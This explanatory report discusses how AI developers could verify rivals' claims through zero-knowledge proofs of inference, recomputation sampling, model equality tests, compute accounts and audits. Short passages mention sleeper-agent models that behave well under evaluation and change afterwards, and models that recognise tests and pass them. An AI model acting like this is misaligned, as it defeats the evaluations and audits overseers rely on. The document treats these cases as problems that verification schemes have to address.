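In this simple version, the verifier sees all three tables. In a zero-knowledge system, the prover commits to the numbers in the calculation and then answers random questions about them in masked form. The prover can derive the questions by hashing its commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the finished proof later without talking to the prover. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) links related random checks through all 64 layers of a language model.

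### Proving a benchmark score

A developer could prove that a committed model achieved a stated score as follows:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The verifier discloses the questions, the grading rule and a random seed that determines any random choice of words.
3. The prover runs the model and generates a proof, for each question, that the committed weights produced the answer.
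4. It also proves that the grading rule gives the stated score for those answers, which can stay secret.
5. The verifier checks the proofs against the commitment without seeing the weights.
6. When the product is in use, the developer can attach a proof to an answer, and the customer can check it against the same commitment.

The prover must commit to a model's weights before it sees the questions, so that it can't train that model on them. An enclave would have hidden the questions, but here the prover sees them, so the verifier needs new ones for the next model.

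South and colleagues demonstrated much of this procedure in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without any back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. The team combined proofs of individual answers into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. Their models were far smaller than today's commercial ones.

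*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then answer questions about the data, such as whether it includes a copyrighted work, and prove that each answer is correct. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but not the model's architecture, which competing developers also want to keep secret.

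### Proof times since 2024

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, which worked on ZkAudit, has built several systems for proving inference (running a trained model). Song reports that in 2024 the group's ZKML system took 3,652 seconds for an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The group's *ZKTorch* (2025) handled a model almost a hundred times larger, but *DiFR* (2025) estimates that it takes about 2,646 seconds per token, which is a word or part of a word. Other teams have achieved the fastest results.

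| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, on average |

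The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different hardware and proved different things. At FlashProve's average rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 seconds. *DiFR* cited an older estimate of 18 days for zkLLM, but that estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, and one proof can cover many. Solberg makes a fairer comparison and finds that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

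Proving time also grows more slowly than model size in some systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, and its proving time rose 8.3-fold while parameter count rose 104-fold. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. FlashProve needs about 39 minutes for its 400 billion parameters, or roughly 6 seconds per billion.

At the *AViD Workshop 2026* meeting in May, Bing-Jyue Chen of Kang's group described how this work had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded that generating proofs as fast as the model runs was increasingly plausible in the coming years. In April, Bicakci had considered such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. The November results make that judgement out of date for a limited number of answers, but not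 for every answer a company serves.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost of proving at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving the answers in the filter test described earlier would cost about $190 for 3,000 requests, or about $1,150 if the testers used all five rewordings every time. Two AI companies could easily afford this. But the proof would cover only the model. The filter is separate software and needs its own proof.

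Rivals can't yet use Sable for secret models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core.

Developers can save most of the proving time by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveal only those along one path through the model. zkLLM needed 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. But each proof includes the actual weights along the path, so a rival that collected many proofs would gradually obtain the model's weights.

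noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results on a single GPU, and a rival has little reason to rely on them until others can reproduce them.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which means signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Developers have their own reason to want this, because it could help them detect whether an employee or intruder had tampered with the model their customers use.

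In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The developer's commitment to the weights is good for roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model efficiently.

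Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Enter.co's *FlashProve* points out that an independent evaluator could use it to confirm that the model it tested is the one in production. That is exactly what a rival needs, but several limits stand in the way:

- By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, with a looser test.
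- FlashProve doesn't check random word choice, which most chat products use. If someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.
- It reveals the model's basic architecture.
- Anthropic tested it on requests of 1,024 tokens, far shorter than many real conversations.

Solberg and Song, who describe most of these limits, each promote a competing system, but Anthropic also acknowledges unfinished work. It has verified the protocol using Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, but can't promise that the technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. This should concern Anthropic more than a rival, because a sound checking program will reject the proof if the generating program makes an arithmetic error, but if the generating program fails to mask the weights properly, it could leak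 them.

Anthropic has delivered the prototype for Meta's public Llama 4 Maverick, not for Claude. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use the system in its products. A competitor therefore still can't get a proof of which Claude model answered a request.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Proofs and recomputation both run into a problem with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, it calculates

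(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first line, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first and rounds 1,008 up. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are processing together. The differences are usually tiny, but when two candidate words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word then builds on different text. Some models also process each word with only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts, and rounding can change which ones they use.

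A proof needs a calculation with only one correct result. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently. In Solberg's test on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The difference in general ability can still be small. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

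A result for one version may not hold for the other, as with the compressed model in the enclave prototype, so the developer should test, prove and serve the same version. Solberg's software for serving the whole-number version generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format when handling 32 conversations at once. A large developer might not accept that slowdown for all its customers.

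Song, an independent researcher, takes the opposite approach and leaves the product's arithmetic unchanged. The system checks randomly chosen steps of the original calculation, allowing for rounding error in each. By default, though, it may accept a response when just under half of the computation or just under half of the tokens are wrong. Stricter limits require more samples and more computing. The full version of the proof has so far covered only a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time.

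### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation takes much less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof. The developer logs its model's inputs, outputs and random seeds, and someone with the committed weights reruns a random sample. Checking 300 responses takes about as much computing time as answering 300 requests, or less, because a model can process a finished answer faster than it can generate one.

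Suppose 1% of responses came from another model and a rerun would expose every one of them. The probability that 300 random responses include at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

It makes no difference whether the developer served a million responses or a billion, as long as the sample is random. More generally, if a share *s* of responses came from another model and a rerun detects each of these with probability *d*, then *n* checks find at least one with probability

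1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ

| Share from another model | Chance that a rerun detects it | Result of 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |

Rounding makes the detection rate uncertain. If the checker demanded identical text, many honest responses would fail, but if it allowed too much variation, a slightly altered model would pass. If rounding alone made 0.5% of honest responses look wrong, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. The companies should measure the rate of false mismatches on a model that both know to be unchanged, and agree on how many mismatches count as a failure.

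Researchers have several ways to tell rounding differences from a substituted model. *DiFR* reuses the original random seed and measures how far the recorded answer differs from what the reference model would have written. According to Song, it separates a model stored at 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* has the provider save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, instructions or precision with no false alarms. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that also works despite differences between runs.

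The hardest substitute to detect might be a copy of the tested model that the developer has retrained just to make it answer questions about weapons. Its other answers could be almost the same as before, so rerunning ordinary conversations might reveal little unless the checker also compares the numerical values inside the models.

Sampling fails if the developer can choose what goes into the log, so the developer should commit to each day's log before the verifier draws the random numbers that select the sample. The verifier can also send requests from ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise as the verifier's, and later ask for proof that those conversations are in the log. If the developer left out 1% of all conversations at random, 300 of these decoys would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

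The verifier should also rerun a separate sample of its own test conversations, because a prover that recognises the verifier's account could send that account's requests to a more cautious model. If the verifier sent 3,000 requests in a month when customers sent a billion, a general sample of 300 would almost certainly include none of them. Rerunning 300 test responses and 300 customer responses against the same commitment would expose a swap in either group.

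### Who may run the check

Rerunning a response requires the weights and the text of the conversation, and a rival can't have either. The prover could rerun the response itself, but the verifier would have no reason to believe the result.

An auditor could work on the prover's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. But the prover would then control the machines, so the auditor would need an enclave or its own hardware to be sure that the machines ran the committed model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The prover brings the weights and the selected records, and the commitments show whether these are the originals. Both sides inspect the checking program beforehand, and only its result leaves the data centre. For this check, the result could be the number of mismatches in each group.

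The same program could keep people from reading customers' conversations. A developer might prefer to include only customers who have agreed to the check, but it could then serve them the correct model and everyone else a different one. Automatically checking all customers avoids this, if privacy law and the developer's contracts allow it.

The neutral data centre's operators would have to protect its copy of the weights from theft, for instance by disconnecting the machines from outside networks and erasing them after each check. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models of low to medium sensitivity, but wouldn't count on it against a determined great power. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

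### Recognising a model from its answers

A verifier that can't get a proof or a rerun can still send the same prompts many times to the tested model and to the product, then check whether the two sets of answers have the same statistical pattern. Asked to name a random city, one model might answer "Paris" 40% of the time and another 15%. A few hundred answers could reveal that difference.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) applied such a test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The researchers could get reference answers because anyone can download Llama. A rival testing a secret model would have to save answers from the original test session and trust that the prover had used the right model then.

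The method also misses partial substitution. Song cites research in which it failed when 20% or fewer of the answers came from another model. In the sampling example, recomputation had a 95% chance of catching a substitution rate of 1%. The verifier also can't tell what caused a difference. The developer might have installed a weaker model or just changed a standing instruction. Comparing answers is therefore most useful as an easy first check that needs no help from the prover. If the patterns differ, the rival has a reason to ask for a recomputation.

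### The right model and the wrong test

The warhead protocol shows that two objects match, but if the accepted warhead were a fake, an identical fake would pass. Proofs about AI have the same limit. A developer can prove that a committed model answered 3,000 questions without a harmful reply, and that the same model now serves its customers, even if the questions were too easy to reveal any danger. The proof establishes that the computation took place, but only people who understand the subject can judge whether the test was good.

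Even a well-designed test may miss a model that changes its behaviour after evaluation. Aguirre and Millet point to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained such a model, called a "sleeper agent". The weights of such a model would be the same in the test and in the product, so the commitment would match, every proof would pass and a rerun would show no discrepancy.

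## Checking how a rival uses its computing power

A developer can prove which model it ran, but this doesn't show that it wasn't training another one at the same time. Promises to slow down have the same problem because they are claims about what a developer is not doing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two steps to slow down in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay also outlined five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to develop more capable ones).

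Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a very large collection of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic wanted time to improve its safeguards and protect its weights. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

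Anthropic also set itself a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei called this an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that sharply criticises both steps.

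### What a rival would need to see

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best public evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company stated that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But Anthropic filed the prospectus before most of the delay had happened, so the filing can't show that the company kept to its plan.

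A rival doesn't need to know what Anthropic first planned. Its own decisions depend on whether the run has begun, so the two companies could agree on a claim that leaves out the plan:

> From 1 December to 11 January, the developer pretrained no new base model above an agreed size, on its own computers or anyone else's. An auditor accounted for all but an agreed share of the chip-hours available to the developer.

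A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Developers make small trial runs before a large one, so without the size limit the companies could argue about when pretraining started.

To check the waiting period, the rival would need to know when the 14 days began, which jobs used the new model during that time, and what those jobs were for. The starting date isn't obvious, because a developer may keep adjusting a model for weeks after pretraining. The agreement should specify which saved version starts the 14 days and whether the wait also covers earlier versions.

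Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any check of this kind requires an account of all the developer's computing power. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. His reason is that a company could always do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. To verify a wait before internal use, he would have an auditor establish several things:

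- No internal job is running the restricted model.
- The auditor can tell internal jobs from customers' jobs.
- A copy of the model that the company sells to customers isn't doing research that then finds its way back to the company.
- The company isn't using a competitor's model for its own AI research.
- No computing power is missing from the records.

Anthropic's rule is narrower, since it allows safety research and doesn't mention competitors' models. This makes the auditor's work harder in one respect, because the auditor has to judge what each internal use of the model was for, whereas under a complete ban any internal use would be a violation.

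Lifland also thinks that delaying training runs achieves much less than slowing the research behind them. If researchers keep improving their methods during a delay, the improvements accumulate and may cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. Someone could also steal the improved methods. Even if a rival confirmed Anthropic's six-week delay, it would not know how much more the January run will achieve than a November run would have.

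### How a compute account works

A compute account is a developer's audited report of how it divided its computing power among different uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that the developer log every job, sort the jobs by use and publish the share of computing power that each use took. A third-party auditor would then verify the figures.

For every job, the log would record the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. Other entries would depend on the kind of job.

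| Kind of job | What else the developer records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Serving customers | The account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the answers feed into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, and any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs being monitored |

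The developer would also keep the text of conversations, except where it has agreed not to retain a customer's data.

An auditor with this log could check most of a 14-day wait. They could list every internal job that used the new model in that period, follow the entries to any research jobs it launched, and read the code to see what those jobs did. The published shares wouldn't help, because they don't show which model did the work.

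To add up the chip-hours, the developer has to convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 60,000 H100s for research and 40,000 newer chips for customers. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 43% of the total (60 ÷ 140), but if each counts as three, only 33% (60 ÷ 180). Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

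Their proposal has a second part, which is to move computing power away from capabilities research. These are their illustrative figures for a company before and after the change:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the answers reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
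| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) count reused answers towards capabilities, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. In the version on the project's blog, they propose a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". Two rivals that promised each other to keep to such a cap would also face the antitrust risk that Holland & Knight describes.

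Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares of computing power every two weeks. Rivals could then learn more than whether a company is pacing. If its research share rose from 20% to 45% in two weeks, for example, they could guess that a large training run had started. The company could instead show the two-week figures only to the auditor, who would publish whether it had stayed below the cap.

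Investors already have a rough version of such an account for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The match with the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example is less informative than it looks, because the prospectus puts safety research, capabilities research and employees' everyday use of Claude in one category. The percentages are also shares of spending, which is an imperfect guide to chip-hours because Anthropic pays more per unit for computing power it rents at short notice.

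### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Their category includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of this. They concede that they can't define the category precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use the rest of its internal computing power for work that greatly improves its models.

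Dean and Larsen's test depends on the effect of the research, while Anthropic's waiting period depends on its aim. Suppose researchers use a new model to find out why an older one gives false answers. They want to make it more honest, but their work will probably also make the next model more accurate and more useful to customers. Anthropic could allow this during the 14 days as alignment work, but Dean and Larsen would count it against the cap. An auditor can easily read a project's stated aim, but the people who wrote it may have wanted the project approved. Judging the project's effect takes expertise and sometimes hindsight.

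Counting by effect could also discourage safety research. A company close to its cap would have to choose between safety research that happens to improve capabilities and research meant to improve them, and it might drop the safety research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how companies count computing power create loopholes. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to make gaming harder and counting more consistent without discouraging responsible work on risks.

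A cruder rule would avoid much of this sorting. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for instance, be required to use all their computing power to run trained models. An auditor would still have to check whom the models were running for, because running a model internally can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model many times and then trains it on the results.

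The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a narrower rule. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as developing applications. The rule would restrict fewer projects, but the auditor would need to know in detail what each research team was doing, which is among the information rivals most want.

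### How much error a claim can tolerate

To let outsiders check the sorting, Dean and Larsen would have each company publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. The company would choose them at random, and each project's chance of selection would be proportional to its computing power. If reviewers agree with all 30 labels, the zero-failure formula from the filter test gives an upper limit of about 9.5% on the misfiled share of that category. If the category takes 11% of the company's computing power, as in the second column of the table, at most about one percentage point of the company's total is misfiled. This assumes that the descriptions are accurate, and it doesn't cover jobs filed under serving customers or missing from the log.

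Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with those incentives, but nobody has tested this estimate on a real company.

Whether such an error matters depends on the claim. If the error is six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might actually use 21%. That would break the cap, but a rival could still easily tell this company from one that uses 66%.

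The same error could undermine a claim about a single training run. Suppose a company has a million chips and plans to pretrain its next model on 100,000 of them. If 6% of its chips, or 60,000, were unaccounted for and worked as efficiently as the others, they could do 60% as much work as the planned cluster. During a six-week delay, they could complete about 25 days' worth of the run, so the real delay would be only 17 days. To keep the delay from shrinking by more than four days, the auditor would have to account for about 99% of the company's chips.

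With the accuracy Dean and Larsen hope for, a rival could verify a large change in how a company divides its computing power more easily than a six-week delay to one run.

### Checks that rely less on the company's log

A developer's own logs of its computing may be inaccurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, surveys ways for one state to check another's use of AI chips without relying on its word. It separates the task of confirming that a developer has described its declared jobs accurately from that of confirming that it ran no others. The paper covers operations that use thousands of chips for months. It concludes that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification, but that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

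Rival companies could borrow some of these methods, though each one would expose different secrets.

| Check | What a rival could learn from the raw data | Could two companies use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Total capacity, suppliers and plans for growth | Yes, through an auditor |
| Power measurements | How busy each site is and when large runs start | Partly, as a check on the log |
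| Network taps | Potentially code, data and weights | No, engineers still have to design suitable taps and ways to analyse the data |
| Rerunning samples of training | Weights, training data and methods | As a trial, on machines that an auditor controls |
| Memory checks | Roughly how large the declared model is | No, still a research idea |
| Interviews and reports by staff | Whatever the staff know | Yes |

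**Chip inventory.** The auditor first works out how much computing power the company could have used. To do this, they can add up purchase and rental contracts, ask suppliers to confirm the totals, and visit data centres to count machines. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount and allocation of computing power can be verified today or in the near future, partly because only a small number of companies have enough of it.

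Some rivals already know part of this inventory because they supply it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has contracts for chips or computing capacity with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which develop their own AI models. Each supplier knows only what it delivers itself. An auditor could ask every supplier to confirm its deliveries and compare the total with Anthropic's log, without showing any supplier the others' figures.

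A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so an auditor can use power readings to detect work missing from the developer's log. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips, and each accounts for 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, including cooling. If the log shows half of them idle, the site should draw 45 megawatts. A reading of 65 megawatts would mean that about 20,000 supposedly idle chips were working. An auditor could make a rough comparison using a data centre's existing meters and bills. Baker and colleagues want purpose-built sensors and better models of how much power each kind of job should use.

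A power reading of 45 megawatts would show that the right number of chips were busy, but not what they were doing. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with arms control. The treaties of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count, and the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

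**Rerunning samples of training.** An auditor can check what the busy chips were doing by recomputing part of the declared work, the method used earlier for a model's answers. During training, the developer saves versions of the model at regular intervals and commits to them. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved version to the next, and compares the results. Repeating 2% of a run takes about 2% of its computing power, which may still be expensive for the largest runs.

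The rerun also shows how much computing power the job needed. If the log records ten million chip-hours for a run and the sample suggests eight million would have been enough, the developer has to explain the other two million. There may be an innocent cause, such as machines that broke down or settings that used the chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data written to fool such a check is an open problem, and they expect verifiers to need separate computing clusters that both sides trust.

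*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketches a system that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips. MIRI advocates an international agreement to halt advanced AI development. In its design, network taps record the traffic on the cables, and computers disconnected from all outside networks later analyse the recordings and rerun the declared jobs. The design keeps the security-critical parts as simple as possible so that both sides can inspect them thoroughly. The fast machines that do the reruns don't have to meet the same standard. Two companies could use this design to keep a prover's data secret, but they would first have to build and test it.

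**Memory checks** are meant to show that a chip has no room for an undeclared model. MIRI treats them as an optional addition to the taps. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared model needs 60. The verifier could fill the other 20 with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing too little time for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. If the developer had overwritten a tenth of the random data, 30 requests would have a 96% chance of revealing it. The check shows only what the chip could hold at that moment, so the verifier would have to repeat it at unpredictable times.

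### Computing power left out of the account

These measurements work only on machines that the auditor knows about. Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will misfile capabilities research or use computing power outside the company. Either can happen without a deliberate lie. For instance, a company might leave out a research partner's machines because it doesn't consider them its own. The agreement should therefore define the company's computing power by who benefits from the work, not by who owns the chips.

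Cloud companies could help find work that a developer has moved elsewhere. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that these companies could probably notice a customer dividing or altering its jobs to avoid regulation. States have stronger tools for finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues include satellite images and national intelligence among these, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the United States and China inspect sites that either country suspects. Companies have no such powers, but a contract could let the auditor visit any site on the inventory at short notice.

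Where the auditor can't look, the rival has to rely on a company statement. Dean and Larsen want each company's account of its computing use to state that the company does no capabilities research on outside machines and has not filed any under the wrong category. They want the account published where a false statement has consequences. It could start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures, where companies face real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then investigate their own companies more carefully before signing. They acknowledge that executives could still lie and employees could hide work from them.

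Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92% if 50 people know, but 23% if only five do. People in the same team influence one another, so the real chances could be lower.

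Embedded assessors can ask staff directly how a company uses its computing power. METR is best placed to do this because it has employee-like access at Anthropic. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge which research the 14-day wait allows, but does not say that anyone is checking. OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, which won't produce a full account of the company's computing power.

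Staff reports and interviews are more useful for checking Anthropic's delay than for checking its 14-day waiting period. A secret pretraining run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and many engineers would have to prepare the data and keep the machines running. But one researcher could break the 14-day rule in an afternoon by asking the new model to improve a training script, perhaps without anyone else noticing. An auditor would need the log of internal use to find such a violation.

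## Judging how much a confidential result shows

A verifier might learn that a rival's filter passed all 3,000 trials in a secure enclave, or that an auditor accounted for 99% of the rival's chips. The verifier can't see the underlying details and has to decide how much to believe the claim. How much the result should count depends on how often the check passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

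### How far a pass should raise belief

Suppose a verifier considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and uses a check that passes 95% of true claims. Out of 200 such claims, 100 are true and 95 of these pass. If the check also passes 30% of false claims, another 30 pass, so 95 of the 125 passing claims are true, or 76%. If it passes 70% of false claims, only 95 of the 165 passing claims are true, or about 58%.

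In general, if *b* is the verifier's belief before the check, *t* the share of true claims that pass and *f* the share of false claims that pass, its belief after a pass should be

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| | Check passes 30% of false claims | Check passes 70% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a pass, starting from 50% | 76% | 58% |
| Belief after a pass, starting from 30% | 58% | 37% |
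| Belief after a failure, starting from 50% | 7% | 14% |

In the payoff example at the start, a developer needed to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival before caution was the better choice. A pass raises an undecided verifier's confidence above that threshold only if the check passes fewer than about 47% of false claims. A verifier that starts at 30% confidence stays below the threshold even after a pass on the better check. A failure is strong evidence against the claim in every case, because true claims rarely fail.

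Several weak checks can together give stronger evidence than one. Three checks that each pass 70% of false claims would raise confidence in a claim from 50% to 71% if their errors were independent. But a model that recognises one test and behaves well for it may also recognise the other two, in which case passing them adds almost nothing.

The value of *f* for a real audit has to be estimated. Planting faults in an old model shows how often an auditor misses them, but the rate in a real audit is probably higher because the developer may hide the problem.

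### Evidence that the developer selected

Suppose an auditor passes 30% of false claims when it has the decisive evidence. If developers with false claims withhold that evidence in 60% of cases, and those cases pass as often as true claims do (95% of the time), the auditor will pass 69% of false claims overall (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 95%). A pass is then about as strong as evidence as one from the weaker check, even though the auditor is as skilled as before.

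Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* gives the example of a lab that deceptively chooses which model its auditors see. A developer can also select evidence without deceit, because it reports only on the tests it thought to run and the incidents it noticed. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, publishes long reports on its own risks, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches used that line to criticize Anthropic's own waiting period.

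METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with different access. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for the misalignment section, and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it had written down, but they couldn't tell what it had left out. METR also had extensive internal data for the section on automated research. It found that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

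Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review, though it removed nothing and METR changed no conclusions. If a developer vetoed every unfavourable review, readers would see only favourable ones, however careless the developer was. A rival should therefore treat a favourable review as weaker evidence if the developer could have vetoed it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had disclosed some alarming facts that it could have withheld. Unflattering detail is some evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about its image would have cut it. But it isn't conclusive, since a company might also admit small faults so that readers believe what it says about large ones.

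Precise questions make it harder for a developer to leave things out. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. These were still OpenAI's own answers. But if some version of a model did worse on the test, a company could leave that out of an unprompted report, while a direct question would force it to admit it, lie or decline to answer.

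### Models that recognise a test

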